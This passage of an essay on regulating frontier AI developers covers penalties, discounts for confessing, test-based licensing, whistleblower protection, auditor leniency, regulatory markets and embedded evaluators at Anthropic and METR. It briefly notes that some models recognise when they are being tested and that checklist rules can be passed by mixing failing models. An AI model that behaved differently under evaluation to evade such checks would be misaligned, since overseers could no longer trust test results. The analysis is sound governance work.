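Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous and that a test costs $30 million. A developer that tests its model and declares any danger expects to lose $180 million, which is the cost of the test plus 30% of the $500 million it loses if it declares a danger. If the regulator punishes only developers that knew of the danger, skipping the test costs nothing. If it also punishes those that did not know, releasing an untested model costs an average of 30% of $pF$. At the earlier penalty of $2,500 million, this is $150 million, so the developer still skips the test. The penalty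 has to rise to $3,000 million before testing is worthwhile. A law that requires the test would avoid some of this problem, although the developer could still test carelessly.

### Discounts for confessing

Sometimes a developer has already broken a rule, for instance by running a dangerous experiment without permission. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much leniency to offer offenders who confess. If the chance of detection is $p$ and the normal penalty is $s$, silence costs an offender $ps$ on average. An offender therefore confesses if the penalty for doing so, $r$, satisfies

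$$r \le ps$$

If the chance of being caught, $p$, is 0.2 and the sanction, $s$, is 1,000, a violator loses no more on average by reporting as long as the penalty for reporting is at most 200. Setting that penalty at exactly 200, an 80% discount, leaves deterrence unchanged because anyone considering a violation still expects to lose 200 on average.

The discount saves work because the regulator doesn't need to investigate companies that confess. Suppose 30 out of 100 companies break a rule and each inspection costs 5. Inspecting a fifth of the companies costs 100 and finds about six violations. If the 30 offenders confess, inspecting a fifth of the other 70 costs 70, and the regulator learns of all 30 violations. For AI, the extra knowledge would probably be worth more than the savings, because other developers could guard against the same failures.

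How much investigative work a confession saves depends on how the regulator operates. Kaplow and Shavell point out that if the authorities know about some harm but not who caused it, one confession ends the investigation. A confession would have helped in 2026, when outsiders had to trace attacks on websites back to AI agents. If inspectors are always on watch, like police officers at the roadside, a confession saves almost no work. An evaluator who works inside a developer every day is closer to the roadside officer.

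The discount for confessing should shrink as the authorities gather evidence. When the chance of detection is 20%, an offender needs 800 off a penalty of 1,000 before it will confess. Once investigators have raised the chance to 70%, 300 off is enough. Offenders may also wait to decide while they learn more about their own chances of being caught. Feess and Walzl found in *Heterogenity and Optimal Sef-Reporting* that the best discount is smaller when offenders' chances differ more, under a simple assumption about how those chances are distributed.

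A sliding discount would have given OpenAI a reason to come forward sooner in 2026. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it, and did not disclose at least one other incident for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Koch campaigns for AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer, but Altman also conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

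A discount on a fine does not reduce the other losses a confession can bring, and this limit matters a good deal for AI. If confessing causes a delay that costs 500, an offender that expects to lose only 200 by staying silent will not confess even if the regulator waives the whole fine. Kaplow and Shavell add that real discounts are often too small, that some offenders underestimate the chance of detection or don't realise they have broken a rule, and that others correctly believe nobody will catch them.

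### Licences that only safe providers would want

A regulator may have to judge a model from a limited number of tests, without ever seeing inside it. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a rule based on such tests can keep every non-compliant provider out of the market without driving away any compliant one.

In their model, a provider's type is $P$, the probability distribution of the evidence its service produces, such as the mistakes it makes on randomly chosen questions. The provider knows $P$, but the regulator sees only a sample. The regulator charges an entry fee $C$ and offers a menu of licences, $\Pi$. Each licence $\pi$ uses the test evidence $Z$ to set the most the provider may earn, up to a cap $R$ that is larger than the fee. The menu must satisfy two conditions.

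Singh and colleagues call the first one obedience. A non-compliant provider must not expect to recover its fee from any licence:

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_P[\pi(Z)] \le C$$

The other condition is feasibility, which requires that every compliant provider can find a licence with

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\pi(Z)] > C$$

If both conditions hold, compliant providers enter the market and the rest choose to stay out, so the regulator doesn't have to tell them apart before they apply.

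#### Why mixtures matter

Let $\mathcal{P}_0$ be the set of all non-compliant distributions. Singh and colleagues prove that a menu meeting both conditions exists if and only if $\mathcal{P}_0$ is closed and convex, which mathematicians call a credal set. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary. Convex means that for any $P$ and $Q$ in $\mathcal{P}_0$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

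$$\lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q \in \mathcal{P}_0$$

In other words, a provider that switches at random between two failing models must also fail.

A licence's value to a mixture of two models is the average of its values to each model, so a licence that is a loss for both is also a loss for the mixture. Any menu that keeps out both models therefore keeps out every mixture of them. If the rule counts some mixture of two non-compliant models as compliant, no menu can carry it out. Conversely, when the set of non-compliant providers is closed and convex, a standard theorem in geometry guarantees a score on which a given compliant provider averages higher than every non-compliant one. The regulator can rescale that score into a licence.

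This excludes some natural rules. Suppose a model must refuse more than 85% of dangerous requests about biology and more than 85% of those about hacking. One model refuses 99% and 80%, and another refuses 80% and 99%, so both fail. A service that sends each request to one of them at random refuses 89.5% of both kinds and passes, although neither model has improved. Any licence that made this service profitable would also make at least one of the failing models profitable.

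Most checklists have this problem, because a provider fails if it misses any one item. The regulator could also ban every mixture of failing models, but it would then reject some providers that meet the rule as written. Or it could set a requirement on the average, such as refusing more than 90% of requests across both subjects. Both models and the mixture average 89.5%, so they would all fail. However, a model that refused 100% of requests on one subject and 81% on the other would pass, even though the checklist may have been meant to exclude such a model.

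#### How to build a licence

One kind of licence pays the full cap $R$ if the provider passes a statistical test and nothing if it fails. Non-compliant providers stay out if their chance of passing by luck is no more than $C/R$, where $C$ is the application fee. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, that is 6%. By the same rule, if a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing and approval is worth $10 billion, a regulator would need to charge at least $500 million to deter the provider from applying, which is far more than ordinary application fees.

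Singh and colleagues also describe licences that work like a series of bets. The provider stakes its fee on its own test results, and its licence grows or shrinks with each result. Suppose a model must pass more than 90% of tests, and the stake grows by 5% after each pass and falls by 45% after each failure. If the model passes exactly 90% of the time, the stake stays the same on average. If it passes 95 out of 100 tests, the stake grows about fivefold.

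#### What the experiments found

In one of three experiments, Singh and colleagues simulated licensing with three banned patterns of results. A provider that mixed all three patterns got a licence when the regulator tested for each one separately, but not when it also tested for mixtures.

They then trained two models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared on water, so a model could do well by looking at the background. One model had ordinary training, and the other had training designed to make it rely less on the background. The regulator needed 300 samples to set up its comparison. After that, the second model's licence rose to the cap of 250, while the first model's never recovered its fee of 15. This was a fairly easy test for the regulator, which had defined non-compliance using a model with ordinary training and so knew what kind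 of failure to look for.

The last experiment simulated a fairness rule under which the gap between two groups' results had to be less than 0.6. Unfair providers stayed out, but so did some that met the rule with a gap of 0.5. Providers took part once the gap was down to 0.45.

#### Providers that want more than money

The results assume that providers maximise their expected profit. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real providers may fear risk, misjudge their chances or coordinate with each other, and that high entry costs may favour large companies. The licences do not physically prevent anyone from releasing a model.

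A developer with motives other than profit can defeat the scheme even if the developer calculates perfectly. Suppose a developer with a failing model expects to earn 10 from a licence that costs 15, but believes that keeping up with an authoritarian rival protects the world and values this at another 20. It will pay the fee and enter, although a purely commercial company would not. The regulator would therefore also need the power to ban a release.

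Frontier models create another difficulty. The theory depends on test results that represent how a model behaves in use, but some models can recognise when they are being tested.

### Whistleblowers

Employees know about many things that no test would reveal, so they can greatly improve the chance of detection. Suppose that inspectors would find a concealed danger with probability 0.2, that $n$ employees know about it, and that each would independently report it with probability $w$. Then

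$$p = 1 - 0.8(1-w)^n$$

If 50 employees know and each has only a 2% chance of speaking up, $p$ rises to 71%, and the penalty needed to make declaring worth a $500 million delay falls from $2,500 million to about $706 million. If fear reduces each employee's chance to 0.2%, $p$ is only 28% and the penalty must be about $1,810 million. Colleagues influence each other, so these values of $p$ are probably too high for a company whose staff all trust its leaders. They still show why a company with something to hide would want few employees to know and those few to be afraid to speak up.

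#### What employees risk

According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

In the autumn of 2026, two days after signing the White House accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an outside evaluator that was investigating the Hugging Face incident. Koch reports that OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and that they replied that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. One said he had been told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Outsiders can't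 tell from these statements who is right. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to an evaluator.

#### What the law protects

American law protects AI employees unevenly. Sayidali and colleagues explain that most state laws protect only people who report a breach of the law, while many of the most serious AI risks are not illegal. The federal law that covers warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger applies only to government employees. By their account, California's AI safety law protects warnings about danger only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who has seen one alarming test result may not know whether it meets that standard. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who the law protects.

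The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI companies. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed. The bill would also cover former employees and contractors, but it was still pending in Congress in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Two senators had proposed adding nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, and Congress had not released that bill's final text by 4 December.

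New York's attorney general has opened a confidential website for complaints about AI companies. From January 2027, a state law will also require large developers to report safety incidents promptly, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. This should help whistleblowers, because an employee who reveals an incident the company hid will be reporting a breach of the law, which ordinary whistleblower laws are more likely to protect.

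#### Whether to pay whistleblowers

Protection from dismissal only limits what employees lose by reporting; it doesn't reward them for doing so. The AI bill offers no reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government part of the money the government recovers.

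Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where rewards are often available because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. This is what we would expect if rewards encourage employees to report fraud, but it doesn't prove that they do, because healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways.

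Rewards may be less suitable for AI safety staff, some of whom chose their jobs for moral reasons. *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), a survey experiment by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, suggested that paying people to report misconduct can be unnecessary or even counterproductive when the misconduct already offends them. A small reward would be the worst choice, because it might make a warning look mercenary without covering what the employee stood to lose. Thirty per cent of California's maximum fine is $300,000, much less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. Ten per cent of a $706 million penalty would be about $71 million, which could tempt people to exaggerate or to delay reporting until the reward grew. Laws should probably first give employees who report strong protection and compensate them for lost pay and shares, before adding large rewards.

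### Assumptions that AI strains

All of these rules require someone to establish what happened. That is fairly easy for a chemical spill and much harder for a capability that appears in some tests but not in others. Suppose the regulator inspects a fifth of developers, the penalty is 1,000, and inspectors miss 40% of the dangerous models they examine and wrongly judge 20% of the safe ones dangerous. The expected penalty is 120 for a developer hiding a dangerous model and 40 for a developer with a safe one. By Kaplow and Shavell's formula, only the difference of 80 deters anyone, compared with 200 if inspectors made no mistakes. The quality of the tests and the incentives of the people who run them therefore matter as much as the size of the penalty.

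The regulator must also keep its word. If Kaplow and Shavell's scheme works perfectly, every offender confesses and the inspectors examine only innocent companies. The government must keep paying for these inspections even though they never find anything, because offenders would stop confessing if they had no chance of being caught. It must also keep its promises to those who confess. After a developer admits that its model is dangerous, the public will press the government to punish it more severely than the rules allow, and if the government gives in, the next developer will stay silent. A reduced penalty for confessing is more credible when it is written into law than when an official promises it, though a legislature can change the law.

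Finally, a penalty deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. If a developer's total worth is $1,000 million, a fine of $2,500 million deters it no more than a fine of $1,000 million. With a one-in-five chance of detection, it expects to lose at most $200 million by hiding a danger, which is less than the $500 million cost of declaring it. To give such a developer a financial reason to declare the danger, the regulator would have to detect at least half of all concealment or make declaring much cheaper.

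## Who checks the developer and who pays the checker

Penalties for hiding a danger work only if somebody is likely to find it. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety practices, may do much of the searching. But evaluators have motives too, and they often depend on the company they examine for fees, access or both.

### Why a hired auditor has reason to be lenient

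Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem at a client. Reporting it raises the chance that the client will replace the auditor by $d$, and the client's future business is worth $V$. If the auditor hides the problem, there is a probability $q$ that somebody exposes this, which would cost the auditor $L$. Let $m$ be the value it places on honesty for its own sake. It reports the problem only if

$$qL + m \ge dV$$

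If an auditor's future business with a developer is worth $50 million and an unfavorable report raises the chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor an expected $25 million. If one false report in 20 is exposed, an auditor that cares only about money will be honest only if exposure would cost it at least $500 million, which is more than many small auditing firms are worth.

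An auditor can please its client without lying, by asking for one more test or calling a worrying result inconclusive. Auditors of frontier AI have many chances to do this because many test results really are ambiguous.

Rules can change each of these quantities. If the client cannot dismiss the auditor, $d$ is close to zero. Re-checking some of the auditor's work raises $q$, and tying the auditor's pay to accuracy raises $L$.

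### The Gujarat experiment

Economists tested changes of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe this work in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010.

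About half of the factories, chosen at random, kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The others were each randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated a random sample of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal.

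The factories responded by cutting their emissions of several air and water pollutants by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make the median factory cleaner than about 58% of factories.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Because these were the same people, the difference probably came from the rules rather than their characters. This is unusually direct evidence that an institution can produce honest reports without having to select honest auditors.

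The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The auditors also measured something that an engineer can measure again with the same instrument. An AI evaluation is harder to re-check, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and two honest evaluators may disagree about what a result means.

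### When checkers compete for customers

Competition often improves a service, but a company that wants to pass an inspection may prefer a lenient inspector. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied this in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), using about 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Drivers chose which garage tested their cars, and state limits on what garages could charge made it hard to compete on price.

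Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which would explain the leniency. Garages were not assigned to neighbourhoods at random, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. But the pressure to be lenient could well be greater for an evaluator of frontier AI, which may have only four or five possible clients, than for a garage that loses one customer among thousands when it fails a car.

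### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets for AI in 2019. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. For example, the government might limit how often a model may give useful help to someone building a weapon, and leave the regulators to work out how to test for this. Competition among the regulators is supposed to produce better tests than a government agency would invent.

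The New York garages show that private regulators might instead compete to be lenient. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways a government could pay private regulators to prevent this. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays the regulator in every case, but the government takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed an unsafe company.

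#### What the companies do

In the model, each regulator first chooses to be diligent or lax. A diligent regulator spends more on staff and tools and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax one never catches one. The companies see which kind of regulator they face before they choose how careful to be.

Two companies then race for a prize. In the main example, a careless company moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but has a 60% chance of a disaster, which would leave it with nothing. If the regulator catches the careless company, it must slow to half the speed of a careful one. The table shows what a company earns under the paper's formulas, with a prize of 100 per unit of time and a safety cost of 1.

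| Regulator | Company | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | Careful | 49 | −1 |
| Lax | Careless | 60 | 30 |
| Diligent | Careful | 49 | 39 |
| Diligent | Careless | 44 | 19 |

Under a lax regulator, each company earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does. Both are therefore careless and earn 30, although they would earn 49 if both were careful. Under a diligent regulator, each company always earns more by being careful.

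#### Why bounties fail

Suppose diligence costs the regulator 1 and the government's payment is 1.2 per company. The regulator can predict how the companies will respond, so it compares the following results.

| Payment method | Diligent regulator, careful companies | Lax regulator, careless companies |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

With a bounty, a diligent regulator frightens the companies into being careful, so it catches nobody and loses the 1 it spent. It does better by being lax. A larger bounty doesn't help, because there is still nobody to catch. It can even strengthen the incentive to be lax if a lax regulator sometimes catches a company by luck. With a 10% chance of a lucky catch and a bounty of 10, a lax regulator expects to earn 1, while a diligent one loses 1.

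With the vigilant payment, a diligent regulator keeps its 1.2 and has 0.2 left after costs. A lax one has to give the money back. If $c$ is the extra cost of diligence and $l$ is a lax regulator's chance of catching a careless company, the payment $g$ must satisfy

$$g > \frac{c}{1-l^2}$$

The chance is squared because both companies are careless and the regulator must catch both to keep its payment. When $c = 1$, the payment must exceed 1 if lax regulators never catch a careless company, and about 1.33 if they catch one half the time.

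Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system works like a cash bounty if it gives the most trust to whoever reports the most violations. Such a system could also tempt regulators to exaggerate. An outside tester whose career advances by finding dangerous flaws, and who earlier seemed a good check on a developer, would have the same problem once developers became careful. The auditors in Gujarat were closer to the vigilant position, since they received their fee whatever they found and, in the second year, earned less if a re-check contradicted them.

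#### How far the result goes

The paper simulates 50 regulators and 50 companies over time, which tend to copy whoever is doing better. When the government pays bounties, regulators become lax and companies remain careless in cases where society would prefer them to be careful. With vigilant payments, many but not all regulators become diligent. If companies become careful out of habit, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a diligent one only 0.2, so regulators can grow complacent and companies careless again.

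Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the simulation, and they probably plan ahead more than they copy each other. This matters little for the comparison, because bounties also do worse in the tables, which assume that everyone calculates perfectly.

The assumption that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed something matters more. If it finds out only with probability $v$, a lax regulator that never catches anyone expects to lose only $vg$, so the payment $g$ must exceed $c/v$. With $c = 1$, a government that discovers one miss in four must set the payment above 4 instead of 1. For some dangers, the government might not learn of a miss until the catastrophe happens. The government would need skilled testers of its own, as Bova and colleagues accept, which makes handing the work to private firms less appealing.

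The paper also compares regulatory markets with a government agency that is as good at detection as a diligent private regulator. The agency made every company careful where society wanted care, but it also slowed companies down where risks were low and speed was valuable. The paper counts this overregulation heavily against the agency, but adds that it stops being an important concern once enough of the harm falls on outsiders. Catastrophic AI risks probably meet that condition, so the model's case for private regulators is weakest for these risks, which worry people most.

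### Licensed verifiers in American law

American legislators have taken up a version of regulatory markets in which the private regulators are independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the government licenses to certify that developers meet safety requirements. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the legal research institute LawAI, describes three such schemes.

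| Scheme | Who licenses IVOs | Must developers use one? | What certification earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026 | Federal government | Yes, if they are among the largest | Compliance with the law; the IVO reports to federal overseers |
| California's SB 813, which failed in 2026 | State attorney general | No | A shield from some lawsuits |
| Connecticut's pilot, enacted in 2026 | State consumer-protection department, up to five IVOs | No | Help in court, but not full protection |

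In all three, the developer would typically choose the IVO and pay it. A developer that can choose its IVO can presumably switch to another one next time. This gives it much of the same power that a company has when it can dismiss its auditor, and that power makes auditors lenient. The government can withdraw a lax IVO's licence, but it first has to notice that the IVO was lax.

The essay objects that this arrangement gives IVOs a financial reason to weaken their standards. It argues for requiring developers to carry insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money if the assessment is wrong.

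Supporters of IVOs reply that the government is poorly suited to checking developers itself, because legislators and agencies understand AI less well than developers do and fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to keep their standards current. In Hadfield's version, the government holds the private regulators accountable for safety. Bova and colleagues add that a developer might pay more for a respected regulator, because customers would trust its verdict.

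These are good reasons to use private experts, but they don't show that developers should choose them. New York licensed its garages too, and garages with more competitors were still more lenient. A respected examiner's name is worth most to a developer that expects to pass. The developers that the public most needs somebody to stop are those that expect to fail, and they would rather have an easier examiner.

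Letting developers choose their IVO can lead to dangerous models being certified even when every IVO is honest. Suppose that each of Connecticut's five possible IVOs has a 10% chance of wrongly certifying a dangerous model, and that their mistakes are independent. A developer that applies to only one IVO has a 10% chance of getting such a model certified. If it can keep applying until one approves, its chance is about 41%. A law could prevent most of this by making developers disclose every application, including failed ones.

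A developer will also search harder for a lenient IVO when certification is worth more, for example when it would save the developer $1 billion in lawsuits. But if certification is optional, few developers will take part unless it benefits them. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by requiring the largest developers to use an IVO. Legislators could go further and have the agency that licenses IVOs also assign them to developers. IVOs would then compete for licences by showing that their tests were accurate, instead of competing for clients.

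### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised that their companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside checkers with access much like an employee's.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, was to test models and safeguards and assess whether the models behaved as intended. Its staff would be able to follow training, speak to Anthropic's employees and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. The details were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*.

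METR, the nonprofit evaluator, received wider access in October, when Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Until then, METR had worked with developers through pilots and separate reviews. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, says that METR had no formal arrangements or access commitments at the time.

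The six evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details when a question requires them. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six have found.

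Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Anything except Anthropic's redactions, which they can publicly dispute |
| Third | About as much as an employee | Much the same as at the second level |

METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the first level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. In October Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

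The right to publish is very important because a finding that stays inside the company can't put much pressure on it. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and Anthropic became more open during the talks.

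#### What METR could and could not publish

METR released two documents about Anthropic on 5 November, while the company was preparing to list its shares. They came from a separate assessment that began before the embedded programme, but they are the best evidence so far of how an evaluator behaves under such terms.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, they found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated AI research. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published this disagreement, especially before a share sale.

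The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers this, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

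Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same ones, and readers have to trust METR about what is missing. Letting a government agency read the full version would reduce this problem without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

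Evaluators also have to trust the developer. In a 2025 pilot review, METR had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and it judged that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Employee-like access should help, because six people inside the company can look for documents that nobody mentioned, though in a company of thousands they will still miss a lot.

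### Conflicts of interest among the evaluators

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make evaluators "meaningfully independent". The letter said that frontier AI companies should not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluators find. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

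#### Accenture

Accenture fails part of the researchers' test. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation. Anthropic doesn't dispute the problem with this, and said in the same announcement that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", which did not yet exist.

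Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. If all of Anthropic's billion went to Accenture, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture as a whole could easily survive losing the contract, but the loss might matter much more to the managers of Faculty, the far smaller business doing the work. Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers, and it could lose those contracts too if it became known for being severe with Anthropic. However, a company of its size has a lot to lose from a scandal, so $L$ in the earlier condition is large.

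#### METR

The accusations against METR concern money, friendships and power. Former White House adviser David Sacks has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. SE Gyges's newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) makes the case in more detail and concludes that METR cannot be one.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. According to its donation page, it also refuses gifts made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. However, METR confirms that the companies give it access and tokens, the units by which they charge for using their models. SE Gyges values these at millions of dollars. METR can't pay salaries with them, but its research would cost more if the companies stopped providing them.

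The essay also reports that METR received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. SE Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. METR raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), and its other funders include the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts. This indirect link alone is therefore weak evidence that METR depends on Anthropic's investors.

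The charge about friendships is better supported, because METR has made the same point about itself. In a passage that SE Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its staff also include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of these ties are hard to avoid, because most people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked on or near one. They still matter, because it is unpleasant to publish a finding that hurts a friend's company. Financial auditing rules would prohibit some of these relationships, and METR could at least keep the people who have them off the relevant assessments.

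SE Gyges is also right that METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't remove its examiners, and Karpf objected to voluntary monitors because no government backs them. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose no fee, but it would lose the access that makes its work valuable to the public and to donors. In the condition for an honest report, $V$ is therefore above zero for METR, though smaller than for an auditor that depends on fees.

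METR disagreed with Anthropic in November, which is some evidence that it can act as a check. But the stakes were moderate, since METR agreed that the risk was low and nobody had to withdraw a model. A harder test would be a case where METR found that Anthropic should stop a profitable release.

### Paying evaluators from a common pool

The Gujarat results suggest how pooled funding could work. A public agency could collect a levy from every frontier developer, choose the evaluators, and pay them the same whatever they found. Anthropic's $1 billion, spread over five years, would be $200 million a year. If the levy raised that much from each of five developers, the pool would have $1 billion a year. A developer that disliked its evaluator could complain to the agency but could not cut off the evaluator's pay. A law requiring embedded evaluators, as Amodei has proposed, would also stop developers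 from sending them away.

Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke equally well, whereas METR, one of the best-known evaluators of frontier models, has about 35 employees. Moving a few experts between developers would also spread each company's secrets to its rivals, or at least make the companies fear this and share less. A fixed term of perhaps three years, which only the agency could end early, would avoid much of that movement and still protect an evaluator who reported bad news. The agency would then need a few experts who had never worked for either side to repeat some of the tests.

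## Liability and insurance for harm that a developer may not be able to pay for

Much of the harm a developer might cause would fall on strangers, so an evaluator's warning does not by itself give the developer a financial reason to fix a problem. Liability law does, by making whoever causes harm pay the victims. Even a developer that cares only about profit then wants to prevent the harm, and courts don't have to work out its motives. As LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) points out, liability also grows automatically with the risk and lets the company choose its safeguards, which is useful because the company often knows best which ones are worth their cost.

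### Strict liability and negligence

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than the law required, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. American law applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*, and wants the law to treat frontier AI in much the same way. At present, victims of AI harm in the United States must prove negligence, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

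To apply a negligence rule, a court must decide what precautions a reasonable developer would have taken, which is hard when practices change every few months. A developer that meets the court's standard also pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no financial reason to look for better safeguards or to ask whether it should build the model. Strict liability gives developers a financial reason to do both, but they would pay even for harm they could not have prevented, which might discourage some useful products.

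### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose that a safeguard costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. It reduces expected damages by $500 million, so a developer that would have to pay for all of the harm installs it. If the developer can lose at most $20 billion, the safeguard saves it only $100 million, and it does not. In general, a developer that cares only about money installs a safeguard if

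$$(p_0 - p_1) \times \min(H, A) \ge c$$

Here $p_0$ is the chance of harm without the safeguard, $p_1$ is the chance of harm with it, $H$ is the size of the harm, $A$ is the most the developer can lose, and $c$ is the safeguard's cost.

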